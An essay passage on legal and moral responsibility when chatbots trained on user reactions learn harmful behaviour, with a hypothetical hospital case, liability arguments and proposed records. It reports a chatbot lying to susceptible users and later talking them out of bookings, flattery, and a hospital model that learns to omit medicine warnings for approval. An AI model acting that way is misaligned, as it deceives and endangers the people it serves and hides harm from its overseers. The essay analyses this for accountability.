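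A developer could easily miss this. A sample of 150 conversations would contain about three with susceptible users, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In the booking case, using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

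The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They also gave the susceptible users profiles that hinted at gullibility or dependence, though they report that the result did not rely on those hints. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward a chatbot in this way.

Later evidence from real people is mixed. Meta's two studies found flattery and needless goodbyes, but they mostly reported averages, which could hide harm to a few users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that how much people like agreement depends on who is asked and how. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral and personal claims, but Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, leaned against it by 2.3 percentage points. The developer decides which of these groups to learn from.

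Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments did not test what happens when a model is trained on users' reactions, so it remains uncertain how often such training would teach a commercial chatbot to single out susceptible people.

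### How much responsibility users take on

Users contribute to the result. If no users had given flattery a thumbs-up, a chatbot trained on their ratings would have been less likely to learn to flatter. One could compare users to voters, each of whom has a tiny influence on a government they choose together.

But voters know they are choosing a government. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up usually means only that they liked the answer, and they cannot see what else the click will train or how much it will count. To stop a chatbot from flattering people, a large share of its users would have to learn what their clicks do and agree to click differently, while the developer can do it by changing one number. Users therefore help shape the objective but have little of the knowledge or control that blame requires. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that training for satisfaction unfairly leaves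 users to catch a chatbot's errors, which most of them lack the means to do.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single ordinary user's feedback can change how a model behaves for everyone. A person who deliberately used that power to spread a falsehood would be to blame, as would people who set out to make Microsoft's Tay produce racist comments. The developer would share the blame if it had let one person's votes count for so much without checking them.

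### A hospital that keeps training its model

In the cases so far, the developer has held three of the four powers, but that changes when a customer buys a model and keeps training it. Suppose a hospital buys a model that drafts letters for patients going home, and retrains it every week. The reward is 1 when a doctor signs the draft unchanged. Busy doctors often delete long warnings about medicines, so the model learns to leave them out. A patient then takes two drugs that should not be combined and is seriously harmed.

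The powers depend on who runs the training.

| Power | The hospital trains its own copy | The developer trains a copy for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which reactions count | Hospital | Developer |
| Weighting them | Hospital | Developer |
| Supplying them | Doctors | Doctors |
| Approving the release | Hospital | Developer, unless the hospital can refuse updates |

Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could resemble the right-hand column.

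In an opinion piece for Mint in October 2026, a partner at the law firm Trilegal argues that the deployer should be liable. His main example is a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. The model could become very good at finding loopholes, including ones that criminals could use, and no test before the sale would have revealed this. He compares the developer to an electricity company, which is responsible for the supply as far as the meter but not for the wiring in the house. Under his proposal, the developer would have to build safeguards that survive further training, and once it had, the deployer would be strictly liable for any harm.

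Strict liability suits a hospital that trains its own copy. The hospital chose the reward, can see its patients, and could have counted the missing warnings, while the developer may have no access to the letters. Strict liability would also give the hospital a reason to ask whether weekly training is worth the risk.

But electricity does not change according to the appliances people plug in. The Mint article itself notes that models seem to lose their safeguards as their weights change, which is a property of the product the developer sold. The developer is also better placed to notice a fault that appears at fifty hospitals, whereas a small clinic might have to pay for a weakness it could not have detected.

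An experiment could help separate the effect of the hospital's reward from forgetting, which almost any further training would cause. Suppose the model omits a necessary warning from 2 letters in 1,000 when the hospital buys it, and from 9 after the hospital trains it. Engineers then give a copy of the original model the same amount of training, but on letters and rewards unrelated to warnings. If the copy omits the warning from 6 letters in 1,000, forgetting accounts for about four of the seven extra failures and the hospital's reward for about three, assuming the two effects add up. Even if they don't, the developer could have run the test with unrelated training before the sale, and a high omission rate would undermine its claim to have built lasting safeguards.

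When the developer runs the training, the case against the deployer is much weaker. But the developer may control the reward without being able to see its effects. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that whoever trains a model typically cannot access the places where people use it. The developer might know that warnings had become rarer, but only the hospital could know that patients needed them.

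That is a good reason to make the two jointly and severally liable, so that the patient would not have to find out who set the reward. But a large developer could use its contract to shift the whole cost onto a small clinic, so the law might have to limit such terms. Under the EU rules on substantial modification, a hospital that retrains a model may in any case become liable as a manufacturer.

The chain can include more than two firms. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor built two versions of Composer on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from that base. Moonshot had no part in choosing Cursor's rewards, but its own training may have left behaviors that Cursor's training did not remove.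 Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2, an omission one of its founders later called "a miss". Until users discovered the connection, a customer trying to trace a fault would not have known that Moonshot was involved.

### Records of who could have changed the reward

Disputes like the hospital's would be easier to settle if the parties kept a record of each of the four powers. Meta's reward models are already labeled with the date of their latest training data, so an investigator could match a version of the chatbot to the preferences behind it. A log of changes would omit anyone who could have acted but did not, so the record should also list who had permission to change the reward or stop a release on each date, and what each had been told.

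An invented record for the hospital might look like this.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could change the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The hospital starts rewarding letters that doctors sign unchanged | Hospital | Hospital |
| 16 March | The developer's monitoring shows that warnings have fallen by a third | Developer | Hospital |
| 30 March | The developer tells the hospital | Both | Hospital |
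| 13 April | A patient is harmed by a letter without a warning | Both | Hospital |

By 13 April the hospital had known about the problem for two weeks and could have fixed it, so it bears most of the blame. If the patient had come to harm on 20 March, the doctors' deletions would have been the same, but the developer would have borne much more of the blame because it had kept the information from the only party that could act on it.

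The parties should also keep the old checkpoints and the reactions used to train them. Engineers could then repeat the training with the same reactions but a different reward, such as one that penalizes missing warnings. If the warnings came back, the hospital could not blame its doctors' habits for their loss. If they did not come back under any reasonable reward, the hospital should have stopped training on those reactions once it knew how they were changing the model.

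Similar records could show that control had passed to users. Suppose a chatbot let each adult decide which of their own reactions counted and how heavily, showed them what the last update had changed, and let them undo it. A user who increased the weight on praise after a clear warning would bear some responsibility for the flattery that followed. The developer would still be responsible for the range of settings it offered and for any effect on people who had never used them.
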